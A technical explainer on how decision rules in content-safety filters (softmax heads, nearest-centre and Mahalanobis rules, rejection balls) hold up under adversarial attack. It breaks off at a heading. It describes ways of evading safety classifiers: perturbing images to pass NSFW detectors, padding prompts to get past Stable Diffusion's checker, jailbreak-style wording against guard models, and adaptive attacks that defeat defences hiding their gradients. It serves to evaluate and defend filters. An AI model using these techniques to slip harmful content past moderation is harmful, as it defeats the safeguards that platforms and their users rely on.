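# Nearest-centre and softmax decision rules in content-safety filters under adversarial attack

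## What decides whether a safety filter blocks an input, and how can the decision be attacked?

A content-safety filter is software that decides whether to allow or block an image or text. Social platforms use filters on uploads, chatbot makers on prompts and answers, and organisations assembling training data on billions of web images. Most of these filters are now neural networks, and as with other neural networks, a person can often change the decision by altering the input in the right way.

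A large network in the filter turns the input into numbers, and a much smaller step, the decision rule, uses those numbers to decide whether to block the input. The usual rule, softmax, weighs the numbers with coefficients learned from labelled examples. The main alternative, the nearest-centre rule, measures how close the numbers are to the average of the safe examples and to the average of the unsafe ones. Some researchers have expected this rule to be harder to attack. If they are right, an operator can make the filter more robust by swapping the rule, without retraining the large network.

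### From input to verdict

When someone uploads a photograph to a forum, the safety filter passes the pixels through an encoder, a network that has usually already been trained on a huge collection of images. The encoder returns a vector of features, which might contain several hundred numbers. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar vectors. The decision rule computes a score from the vector, and the filter blocks the photograph if the score is at or above a threshold chosen by the operator. The filter processes text the same way, with words or word fragments ("tokens") in place of pixels.

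Many image filters use a small learned layer, called a head, as their decision rule. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe conventional image safety classifiers as a feature extractor plus a head, and four of the five they tested use OpenAI's CLIP as the feature extractor. A well-known example is the detector for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images from LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets. It is a shallow head on CLIP features, trained on 240,000 examples. LAION used it to remove 176 million images, about 3 percent, from its LAION-5B collection, according to Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*.

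A guard model works differently on the surface. It is a language model that its developers have trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and the label comes out as a word. Google's ShieldGemma receives the user's text, a safety principle (no hate speech, for instance) and the question whether the text violates the principle, with the instruction to start the answer with "Yes" or "No". The filter has no need of the written answer. Google's *Model Page* describes a "scoring mode", which uses only the probability that the next token would be "Yes" or "No". *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the formula for the score:

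$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

LL is the log likelihood of the token, and T and α are settings. A larger T reduces the difference between the two answers, and a larger α moves the score towards one half. ShieldGemma's own evaluation used T = 1 and α = 0. With these values, the formula reduces to a softmax over two options, so the score depends only on the difference between the two raw token scores (the "logits"). Google's sample code prints a score of 0.731, which corresponds to a "Yes" logit one unit above the "No" logit.

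The filter compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to block the input. The *ShieldGemma* page for a Mozilla.ai software library gives a default threshold of 0.5, which operators can change. A prompt passes if its score is below the threshold, so one scoring 0.731 would fail by default. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that calculates the score the same way, but with "safe" and "unsafe" as the candidate first tokens. Lowering that platform's threshold catches more borderline unsafe content but raises more false alarms. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) applies the Yes/No formula to images.

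Moving the threshold only helps if the scores are spread out, and some guard models' scores are not. Reasoning guards write out an argument before they give a verdict, so the verdict is presumably settled before they generate the verdict token. For the reasoning guard tested in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8 percent of the scores lay at zero or one. When the testers limited false alarms to 1 percent of safe inputs, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of unsafe inputs that it catches. A guard that gives the label immediately had much more reliable scores, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average.

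A filter can also classify a prompt from the language model's internal state instead of its answer. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) run labelled prompts through an ordinary language model and take the vector at the last token of each. They average the vectors of the safe and harmful prompts separately to get two class centres, then assign a new prompt to the class whose centre is closer. They measure this by Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the features vary a lot. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, describes this type of rule as having no learned coefficients, only means and covariance estimates. The filter that Chrabąszcz and colleagues propose does add a small learned rule, which combines the distance comparisons from several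 layers of the language model using learned weights and a sigmoid.

The remaining option is to compare an input with individual stored examples instead of class averages. Croce and colleagues built an experimental NSFW detector this way, using 1,500 stored images: 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 suggestive, with the last group serving as a buffer for doubtful cases. The detector gives a new image the class of the stored image whose features point in the most similar direction.

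Real filters do not always fit one of these types. Q16, a popular image filter tested by Qu and colleagues, resembles a nearest-centre filter in that it compares an image's CLIP features with two reference vectors, one for each class. However, its developers found these vectors by optimisation rather than by averaging, so it is closer to a learned head.

### What an attacker may change

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier err. For images, the attacker usually starts with a picture that the filter classifies correctly. The attacker computes how changing each pixel value would affect the filter's error (the gradient), shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this a hundred times or more. After every step, the attacker trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit.

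Without a limit on how much the image can change, an attacker could get past the filter by substituting a harmless image. A common limit is 8/255. Digital images typically store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range. People rarely notice changes this small. But the attacker can change every value at once, and a 224 by 224 image has 150,528 of them, so many tiny changes that push the features in the same direction can move them a long way. Croce and colleagues allowed 8/255 in their attacks on NSFW detectors, while Qu and colleagues allowed 0.01, or about 2.6 steps out of 255, so their robustness figures are not comparable.

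The limit is a convention for comparing defences, and it describes real attackers poorly because they can crop or redraw a picture. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats robustness within the limit as necessary but not sufficient.

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because a reader can see every changed letter and one changed word may reverse the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) instead proposed four kinds of requirement, covering meaning, grammar, overlap with the original characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They illustrated these with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" breaks the requirement on meaning, "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar, and a string of garbled spellings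 breaks the one on character overlap. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is grammatical, but it would make a reader suspect tampering. An attack's measured success depends heavily on how strictly the tester enforces these requirements. When Morris and colleagues tightened the checks on meaning and grammar in an attack on text classifiers (for sentiment, not safety), its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent.

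Even these requirements mostly don't apply to filters in front of chatbots. An altered picture of a cat is a valid test of a classifier only if it still looks like a cat, whereas a harmful request is harmful in any wording. The attacker therefore has no original to stay close to, as Rando and colleagues point out, and can use role-play, add a suffix of gibberish or bury the request in a very long prompt. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes the remaining constraint to the need to make discrete changes in natural language. One could add that the chatbot must still understand the request well enough to give the harmful answer, which is hard to express as a number. So a robustness figure for a text filter applies only to the attacks tested, and can stop being accurate when somebody thinks of a new one.

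### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the entire system, including the encoder and the decision rule, and can compute gradients through all of it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Commercial models are normally black boxes to outsiders. Qu and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-4V out of their adversarial tests because they had no access to its gradients, so its absence from the results is not evidence that it would have withstood the attacks.

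Grey-box attackers know part of the system, which is realistic for safety filters because so many use a public encoder. In experiments by Croce and colleagues, the attacker has the encoder but has never seen the stored images or the head. The attacker takes 16 images from the target class, such as harmless ones, and alters the unsafe image until its features are close to theirs. The attack doesn't use the decision rule. Any rule that classifies those 16 images as safe, whether by a learned head or by distance, will probably classify the altered image as safe too. This attack hid most unsafe images from the LAION detector, and a white-box attack hid all of them.

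Because of that difference, it matters whether an attack is static (made without regard to the defence being tested) or adaptive (designed against that defence).

### Which errors count

A filter's miss rate is the share of unsafe inputs that it allows, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe inputs that it blocks. These rates can differ widely. Qu and colleagues found that Q16 missed 31 percent of hateful images and blocked 17 percent of safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14 percent and blocked 43 percent.

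Most attackers want only one kind of error, in which the filter passes harmful input as harmless. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) gives the example of a person who writes a phishing email and wants the spam filter to classify it as harmless. The same holds for malware, financial fraud, and attempts to get pornographic images into a public dataset. Attacks in the other direction are also possible, since someone might want to get a rival's posts blocked or overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms. Croce and colleagues tested both directions but still regard unsafe images that pass as safe as the most worrying outcome.

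Overall accuracy is a bad guide to this threat because unsafe inputs are usually rare. If 50 of 1,000 inputs are unsafe, a filter that lets all 50 through can still be 95% accurate.

| | Unsafe inputs allowed | Safe inputs blocked | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter at all | 50 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95.0% | 100% | 0% |
| A fairly good filter | 5 of 50 | 57 of 950 | 93.8% | 10% | 6% |
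| The same filter, with every unsafe input successfully attacked | 50 of 50 | 57 of 950 | 89.3% | 100% | 6% |

By accuracy, having no filter beats having a fairly good one. And an attack that defeats the filter completely costs it only 4.5 points.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attack within a stated limit. It has the same flaw when testers compute it over safe and unsafe inputs together. It also depends on the denominator. Qu and colleagues attack only the images that the classifier got right beforehand, whereas Croce and colleagues report shares of all the test images in a class. If a filter is right on 80 of 100 images before an attack and on 60 of those 80 afterward, its robust accuracy is 75 percent by the first method and 60 percent by the second.

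A defender can take advantage of the one-sided threat by making the filter stricter. With a two-way softmax and a threshold of 0.5, the attacker has to bring the "Yes" logit just below the "No" logit. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker has to bring it about 2.2 units below. A stricter filter also produces more false positives. Any rule that produces a usable score can be made stricter in this way, so two rules need to have the same false-positive rate when their robustness is compared.

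### Changing only the rule

The attacker controls the input, and the encoder converts a change in the input into a movement of the features. The decision rule sets the border between safe and unsafe, and therefore the margin, which is how far the features of an unsafe input must move before the verdict changes. It does not affect how far a given change in the input moves the features. The rule can also make it easier or harder for an attacker to compute which direction to move the features, but making this harder is less dependable protection than a larger margin. The question is therefore whether changing the rule, with the encoder held fixed, makes the attacker's task harder.

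Comparisons between complete filters seldom show which decision rule is more robust. Croce and colleagues compared their stored-example detector with LAION's learned head, but the two used different versions of CLIP, and the number of stored examples was less than 1 percent of the size of the head's training set. Any gap in robustness could therefore come from the rule, the encoder or the data. A clean test would use the same encoder and examples for both rules, match their false-positive rates, and give the attacker equal knowledge of each. Much of the evidence that comes close to this standard is from general image classifiers, which sort photographs of animals and vehicles, rather than from safety filters.

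## How do nearest-centre and softmax rules divide the same features?

A decision rule with two verdicts divides the space of possible features in two. The filter passes inputs on one side and blocks those on the other. The softmax rule and the plain nearest-centre rule both have a flat boundary, but usually in different places. Some variants of the nearest-centre rule have boundaries that aren't flat.

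### The two formulas

The softmax rule has a learned weight vector w and a learned number b, the bias, for each class. It multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the products (the dot product, written w·z for features z). It then adds the bias and turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot z + b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot z + b_k}}$$

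A filter with two classes needs only the difference between the two scores. Let w and b now stand for the unsafe class's values minus the safe class's. The probability of "unsafe" is then 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b)), which is the sigmoid, and at a threshold of 0.5 the filter blocks whenever w·z + b is above zero. The points where it equals zero form a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. Changing the threshold shifts this boundary without tilting it. Multiplying w and b by ten moves the probabilities on both sides closer to 0 or 1 but leaves the 0.5 boundary where it was.

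The nearest-centre rule picks the class whose centre m has the smallest squared distance to the input's features:

$$|z-m|^2 = |z|^2 - 2\,m\cdot z + |m|^2$$

The term |z|² is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class wins. Without it, the smallest distance belongs to the class with the largest value of

$$m\cdot z - \tfrac12 |m|^2$$

This has the form of a softmax score, with the centre as the weight vector and −½|m|² as the bias. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) made the same expansion in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, for image classifiers that learn a new class from a handful of examples. Their classifier feeds the negative squared distances into a softmax, which gives the same probabilities as a learned head with weights 2m and bias −|m|². The only structural difference is in the bias. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) points out that training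 can set the bias of an ordinary layer freely, whereas the centres and the input determine the bias of a distance layer.

For example, suppose a filter uses two features, with the safe centre at (0, 0) and the unsafe centre at (4, 2). The safe score is always zero and the unsafe score is 4z₁ + 2z₂ − 10, so the filter blocks when 4z₁ + 2z₂ exceeds 10. The boundary crosses the segment between the centres at a right angle, at the midpoint (2, 1). With several hundred features, the same formula applies and the boundary is still flat and halfway between the centres.

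### Reading a softmax head as a distance rule

Suppose a head trained on the same features blocks when the first feature exceeds 2. Although it doesn't measure distances, it is also a nearest-point rule, because the first feature exceeds 2 exactly when the features are closer to (3, 0) than to (1, 0). The points (4, 5) and (0, 5) give the same decisions. For any two-class linear head, one can find such a pair by starting at any point on the boundary and moving the same distance perpendicular to it in each direction.

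With two verdicts, "nearest-centre" describes where the reference points come from, not the shape of the boundary. The nearest-centre rule uses the average of each class's training examples as its reference point. A learned softmax head puts its boundary where the training loss is lowest, and that boundary can be described in terms of nearest points afterwards. The two boundaries may nearly coincide, particularly if neural collapse has drawn each class's features towards its centre.

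With more than two classes, the two rules match less closely. *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the nearest-centre rule as a Voronoi diagram, which divides a space by nearest point. A linear head with arbitrary biases gives a power diagram, which subtracts a fixed amount for each class from the squared distance to that class's centre. When every bias equals −¼|w|², these amounts cancel and the head becomes a nearest-centre rule with centres at w/2.

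Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020) made a broader claim in the title of their paper, *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*. The k-means algorithm groups points by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest centre and then moving each centre to the mean of its points. Hess and colleagues consider a network without biases in which the number of features is at least the number of classes minus one. Adding the same vector v to every class's weights adds v·z to every score, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. They choose v so that all the shifted weight vectors have equal length. With these vectors as centres, the |m|² terms are equal, so the class with the highest dot product also has the nearest centre.

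The proof is simple and clearly correct for two classes, but it establishes less than the title suggests. It covers the assignment step of k-means but not the averaging step, because the centres come from the last layer's weights and need not lie near the training examples. Hess and colleagues note that a centre can have negative coordinates, which no input can match if the encoder produces only non-negative features, as many do. The proof also requires a condition that the theorem omits. If three classes have weight vectors on one straight line, no choice of v gives them equal lengths, since no point is equally far from three points on a line. The missing bias matters less, because one can treat it as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1.

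The paper shows that softmax confidence is different from closeness to a centre. When all the centres are equally far from the origin, each class's region is a cone with its tip at the origin. As features move outwards along the middle of the cone, their softmax probability for that class keeps rising, even when they are far past the class's centre.

Hess and colleagues tried a confidence that falls with distance, e^(−|z − m|²), where z is the input's feature vector and m is the actual mean of a class's features. They also retrained the encoder to bring features close to these means. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, single-pixel attacks succeeded on 33 to 52 percent of images with the ordinary networks and 5 to 18 percent with the retrained ones, which were about as accurate. This is weak evidence for the distance rule because the encoder changed along with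 the rule, and because an attacker limited to one pixel is much weaker than one who can alter every pixel slightly.

There is better evidence on how closely the two boundaries agree in ordinary use. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) took image classifiers already trained with softmax, computed the class means and replaced the softmax head with a distance rule. On three datasets, the distance rule classified unattacked images about as accurately as softmax. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which tilts the boundary relative to the one Euclidean distance gives.

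### What tilts or bends the boundary

With Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the square of the Mahalanobis distance is

$$d_M^2(z,m) = (z-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-m)$$

If both classes share the same Σ, the quadratic term in z is again the same for both and cancels. Lee and colleagues show that the result is a softmax rule with weights Σ⁻¹m and bias −½mᵀΣ⁻¹m plus the logarithm of the class's frequency. The boundary is therefore still flat, but no longer at right angles to the line between the centres. If both classes in the example vary twice as much in the second feature as in the first, the boundary becomes 4z₁ + ½z₂ = 8.5, which is nearly vertical and close to the learned head's boundary at z₁ = 2.

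Tilting the boundary can matter a great deal on real safety data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested their filter for harmful prompts using the last layer of each of four language models. Switching from plain to Mahalanobis distance raised the average F1 score by 6 to 10 points, for instance from 77.2 to 86.3 on Llama. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of blocked prompts that are really harmful. Both distances give a flat boundary, because the two classes share one covariance in the Mahalanobis version, so most of the gain presumably comes from a better angle.

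If each class has its own covariance, the quadratic part no longer cancels and the boundary curves. When safe inputs are tightly grouped and unsafe ones widely scattered, the safe region can be an ellipse around the safe centre. Chrabąszcz and colleagues write their formula with one covariance per class but use a single shared covariance to save memory. The full filter's boundary still isn't flat, because the filter adds up probabilities from several layers.

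Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. With one reference vector per class, the boundary between two classes is flat and passes through the origin. Qu and colleagues describe Q16 as working this way. If the features and centres all have length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the nearest centre is also the most similar one. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, observes that a distance classifier built on such features has the same form as a dot-product head, so there is little reason to expect cosine similarity by itself to bring special protection. When features are not scaled to length one, the choice between cosine and squared distance does affect accuracy. Snell and colleagues found squared distance considerably better in their few-shot image tests. They suspect this is because the mean of a class's examples minimises the total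 squared distance to them, but not the total cosine distance.

One centre per class is a poor summary when the class isn't grouped around its middle. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) describes two classes whose centres are very close together, both lying between the points of one class. "Unsafe" may well be a class that one centre summarises poorly, since the average of gore, pornography and hate symbols may not resemble any of them. The tutorial's remedy is to run a clustering algorithm inside each class to find several centres, then assign each input to the class of the nearest one. The boundary is then made of flat pieces joined at angles. The gain may be small if training has already shaped the features around the nearest-centre rule. Wang quotes results for the image classifier Deep Nearest Centroids, which reached 77.80 percent accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection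 with several centres per class and 77.31 percent with one, compared with 77.52 percent for a learned head.

The detector built by Croce and colleagues compares an input with every stored example, so each example acts as its own centre. Each piece of the boundary lies halfway between a safe example and an unsafe one, and a single mislabelled example can move it.

### Distance with a limit

All of these rules assign a class to every input. In the example, an input at (400, 200) is a hundred times as far from the origin as the unsafe centre, but the nearest-centre rule still classifies it as unsafe. It classifies an input at (−400, −200) as safe. Rejection limits how far an input can be from a class centre and still be assigned to that class. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) added rejection to the nearest-centre rule so that an image classifier could label an object "unknown", and *Online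 Open World Recognition* (2016) describes the accepted region as a ball around each class mean.

Unless a safety filter can send unfamiliar inputs to a human reviewer, it has to either allow or block them. It can therefore use a ball around a class centre in two ways. It can block only inputs close to the unsafe centre, which lets everything unfamiliar through, or allow only inputs close to the safe centre, which blocks everything unfamiliar.

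The checker that ships with the image generator Stable Diffusion is of the permissive kind. It compares an image's features with those of a list of sensitive concepts (17 according to *DiffGuard* (2024), 20 according to Qu and colleagues) and blocks the image if its cosine similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold. An image doesn't have to resemble anything harmless to pass. *DiffGuard* describes a simple way to evade the checker by putting the sensitive concept in a longer prompt, so that the image's similarity to the concept falls below the threshold.

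An unsafe input with features z = (3, 1) illustrates how much the form of the rule matters. Its margin from a flat boundary is |w·z + b|/|w|. For a ball, the margin is the difference between the radius and the input's distance from the centre. The last column of the table assumes that safe features are normally distributed around (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Rule | How far (3, 1) must move to pass | Where it crosses the boundary | Safe inputs blocked |
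| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block if nearer to the unsafe centre than to the safe one | 0.89 | (2.2, 0.6) | 1.3% |
| Learned head: block if the first feature exceeds 2 | 1.00 | (2, 1) | 2.3% |
| Block only within radius 2 of the unsafe centre | 0.59 | (2.6, 0.6) | 0.4% |
| Allow only within radius 1.5 of the safe centre | 1.66 | (1.4, 0.5) | 32% |

The three rules that measure distance to a centre include the ones with the smallest and largest margins. The learned head, which doesn't measure distance, has a slightly larger margin than the plain nearest-centre rule here, but that depends on the input. For an unsafe input at (2.5, 2), the nearest-centre margin is again 0.89, while the learned head's is only 0.50. The difference between the two balls is more systematic. An attacker can leave the permissive ball by the shortest route, but has to reach a particular place to get past the strict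 one. Whether a filter allows or blocks unfamiliar inputs can therefore matter more than whether it measures distance.

### What strict acceptance costs

The strict rule in the table achieves its margin by blocking about a third of safe inputs. Widening its radius to 2.96 reduces this to 1.3 percent, the same as for the nearest-centre rule, but also reduces its margin for (3, 1) to 0.21. If the nearest-centre boundary is instead moved towards the safe centre until that rule also blocks 32 percent of safe inputs, its margin rises to 2.68. At equal false-positive rates, the flat boundary protects better against this input, because the ball also blocks safe inputs on the side facing away from the known unsafe ones. However, the ball offers some protection against kinds of unsafe input absent from the training data. For example, the ball of radius 1.5 blocks an unsafe input at (−3, 0), which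 passes the nearest-centre rule without any attack.

With hundreds of features, a ball around the safe centre also poorly describes where safe inputs lie. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from the mean for 10,000 safe texts with 1,024 features each. The distances closely followed the distribution expected for independent, normally distributed features. Under that distribution, the typical distance is 32 standard deviations, and 90 percent of texts lie between about 31 and 33. Safe texts therefore form a thin shell around an almost empty interior, and a radius much smaller than the shell's would block nearly all of them. A radius just large enough to include the shell also admits the interior, where an attacker might place an input that resembles no real safe text.

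Ganguly and colleagues' *Trust The Typical* proposes a text filter that learns only from safe examples. By plain distance, a randomly chosen toxic text was farther from the safe mean than a randomly chosen safe one about 73 percent of the time. Mahalanobis distance raised this to 94 percent. The finished filter uses three encoders to compare each text with its neighbours among stored safe texts, rather than with a single centre, and blocks whatever is atypical. On the OffensEval dataset, with the threshold set to catch 95 percent of harmful texts, it blocked 2.0 percent of safe ones, while the best rival blocked 75.2 percent.

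I would discount that figure heavily were it the only evidence, and so should an operator.

The safe texts in the test were held-out instructions written for chatbots, whereas OffensEval consists of tweets, so a filter could score well by telling tweets from instructions. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75 percent fewer wrongly refused prompts on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Telling tweets from instructions would not as easily explain that result.

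Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, removed the difference in subject matter between safe and unsafe text. One of the datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains pairs of chatbot answers to the same prompt, with one answer labelled safe and the other unsafe by human labellers. Kadadekar scored each answer by its cosine similarity to the mean of the safe answers and set the threshold to let through 5 percent of unsafe answers. Across four general-purpose encoders, this rule accepted only 4 to 6 percent of the safe answers. Scoring along the direction from the unsafe mean to the safe mean, which is the nearest-centre rule with an adjustable threshold, accepted 15 to 26 percent. Neither rule would be usable as a filter, but using the unsafe mean helped considerably. On another dataset, BeaverTails, the gain was small and uncertain.

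This happens because safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts share a topic, so their means point in nearly the same direction, and similarity to the safe mean largely measures topic. Suppose the features have length one, safe answers average (0.6, 0) and unsafe answers average (0.7, 0.1). The unsafe answers then have an average similarity of 0.7 to the safe direction, compared with 0.6 for the safe answers. No one can tell from safe examples alone whether unsafe answers score higher in this way. Kadadekar limits the finding to cosine similarity with a single mean. The finding does not refute filters that also model how safe inputs vary, such as the one by Ganguly and colleagues.

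### From features back to the input

The margins in the table are distances between features, but an attacker changes pixels or words. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out that a nearest-centre rule is linear in the encoder's output, not in the input. A boundary that is flat in feature space can be intricately folded in image space because the encoder is nonlinear.

The Lipschitz constant L of an encoder is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. If the input changes by δ, the features move by at most L × δ, so an attacker must change the input by at least 0.89/L to cross a margin of 0.89. The largest margin in the table is 2.8 times the smallest, so an encoder with a Lipschitz constant 2.8 times as large could cancel the best rule's advantage over the worst.

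Hess and colleagues derive a related lower bound on the input change needed to turn class A into class B. It equals the distance between the two centres, minus the distances from the original features to centre A and from the altered features to centre B, all divided by L. For the nearest-centre rule in the example, this gives (4.47 − 1.41 − 2.28)/L, or 0.78/L, slightly below the exact 0.89/L. For features far from both centres, the bound can fall below zero and guarantee nothing. Calculating L exactly is also impractical for large networks, so proving that a real filter is robust requires other methods.

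L does not show that encoders stretch some directions more than others. Suppose the attacker can shift only the second feature of the input at (3, 1). The learned head does not use that feature, so the attack can never succeed against it. The attack succeeds against the nearest-centre rule after a shift of 2.00, and against the ball around the unsafe centre after 0.73. If the attacker can shift only the first feature, the attack succeeds against both the learned head and the nearest-centre rule after a shift of exactly 1.00. The same two boundaries can therefore be equally robust with one encoder and differ greatly in robustness with another.

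## What changes when the attacker knows the rule?

An attack that moves the features in a poor direction has to move them farther than the margin, or it fails. Measured robustness therefore depends on the attack as well as the filter. A static attack usually increases an ordinary softmax loss. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies the defence, including its decision rule, and chooses an objective to optimise that corresponds to beating it.

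Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed how much this can matter in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked thirteen published defences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. By then nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017, but the testers had often reused an attack that someone else had designed for a different defence. The tests of distance rules discussed below come from the same field, so they involve digits, animals and vehicles, not unsafe content.

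### When a softmax loss has nothing to follow

One of the thirteen defences used a nearest-centre rule with an encoder trained to gather each class's features around a fixed centre. Its designers had tested it with standard attacks, which need a score for each class, so they used the negative distance to each centre as the score and applied a softmax. An attack on this softmax reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24 percent.

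Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the scores were abnormal, with the highest typically near 0 and the others near −200. A softmax turns a gap of 200 into a probability of e^−200, or about 10^−87, which the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks rounds to zero. The winning class then has a probability of exactly 1. If it is the correct class, the loss and its gradient are both zero. Standard attacks can work with a tiny gradient because they rescale it or use only its sign, but a zero gradient gives them no direction.

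The attackers divided all the scores by a large constant, which doesn't change which class wins but reduced accuracy to 18 percent. They then dropped the softmax and directly minimised the squared distance to the centre of a wrong class, trying each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5 percent, with pixel changes limited to about 8/255. Trying several target classes may explain some of that drop, but Tramèr and colleagues say that tricks of this kind usually lower accuracy by a few percentage points, so the new loss probably accounts for most of it.

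A distance rule can cause this problem without any special training. In the earlier example, the safe centre is at (0, 0), the unsafe centre at (4, 2) and an unsafe input at (3, 1). The squared distances are 10 and 2, so a softmax of their negatives gives "safe" a probability of about 0.0003, which is small but usable. Multiplying every feature by ten doesn't change the filter's verdict on any input, or the change to the input needed to evade it. But the squared distances become 1,000 and 200, and the probability of "safe" becomes e^−800, which the computer stores as zero. A softmax attack then stalls, making the filter look robust.

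The difference between the two squared distances doesn't obscure the direction of attack, as the exponential in the softmax does. With two centres, this difference is a linear function of the features, so its gradient with respect to them is the same everywhere.

### Gradient masking and its signs

This is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence looks robust only because it hides the gradients an attack follows. Inputs that fool the classifier still exist close to the original ones. Another of the thirteen defences masked its gradients on purpose. It kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image switched different parts of the network on and off. Its designers reported 50.0 percent accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image,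 which smoothed out the effect of this switching, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent.

One sign of masking is that attacks fail even with very large perturbations. A defence that combined many small classifiers reportedly kept nearly 40 percent accuracy when every pixel could change by half its full range. An attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier would give them all the same label. With ten equally common classes, that label would be right for only a tenth of the images, so an attack that leaves 40 percent correct is clearly failing. It failed because a chain of sigmoids and logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable. After removing that chain and strengthening the attack, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) from the reported 57 percent to under 5 percent.

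If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, that is also a sign that the white-box attack is flawed, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The same reasoning applies when a single-step attack finds adversarial images that a many-step attack fails to find. Testers should also be suspicious if dividing the scores by a constant changes the result.

The black-box check is only as good as the attack it uses. Many testers build adversarial images against a substitute network and then try them on the real one. These transfer attacks take little compute but typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so testers generally can't use them to refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50 percent. Attacks that query the real classifier are much more informative if the tester runs them until they stop improving.

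### Generative classifiers

A defence can pass these checks and still be weak. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested classifiers that learn what the inputs of each class look like. The score for a class is the log probability of the input and that class occurring together, which measures how well the input fits the class. These classifiers are closely related to the distance rules. If each class is normally distributed with the same covariance and the classes are equally common, the highest-scoring class is the one whose centre is nearest by Mahalanobis distance. Li and colleagues used a more flexible model, a variational autoencoder, which turns an input into a short random code and tries to reconstruct the input from it.

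The detectors were expected to be robust because of the "off-manifold" conjecture, which holds that adversarial inputs lie far from the real data. An adversarial image of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" should look like a very improbable dog. The detectors therefore reject inputs that fit poorly or whose class probabilities are unlike those seen in training.

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who could compute gradients through the classifier but didn't know about the detector. They also checked for gradient masking with a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores. The table gives the accuracy of their most robust design.

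| Images | Limit on pixel changes (full range = 1) | After white-box attack | After black-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 29.7% | 79.0% |
| Aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 83.9% | 95.2% |

The white-box attack did better on both datasets, so the researchers concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. Their joint attack on the classifier and detector reduced detection but left more images correctly classified, which suggested that an attacker couldn't beat both at once. They did not claim robustness to every possible attack.

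Tramèr and colleagues found that much simpler attacks worked better. Each class score combined four terms and involved a good deal of randomness. When run repeatedly on the same unaltered digit, the digit classifier mislabelled it 5 to 10 percent of the time. Only one of the four terms differed much between classes, so the attack targeted that term alone and averaged over more random samples. It reduced accuracy to under 5 percent on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although the attack took no account of the detector, the detector caught only 20 percent of the attacked digits and 10 percent of the attacked photographs.

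They then looked for attacks that would fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. The CIFAR-10 version took its features from a standard image network, so they altered each image until its features resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. This attack succeeded every time. On MNIST, the combined attacks succeeded with 90 percent probability, and with 100 percent once the attackers fixed the random numbers.

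The black-box check by Li and colleagues compared two attacks that were both far weaker than the best available. A white-box attack may beat a weak black-box attack and still be weak.

### Rejecting by Mahalanobis distance

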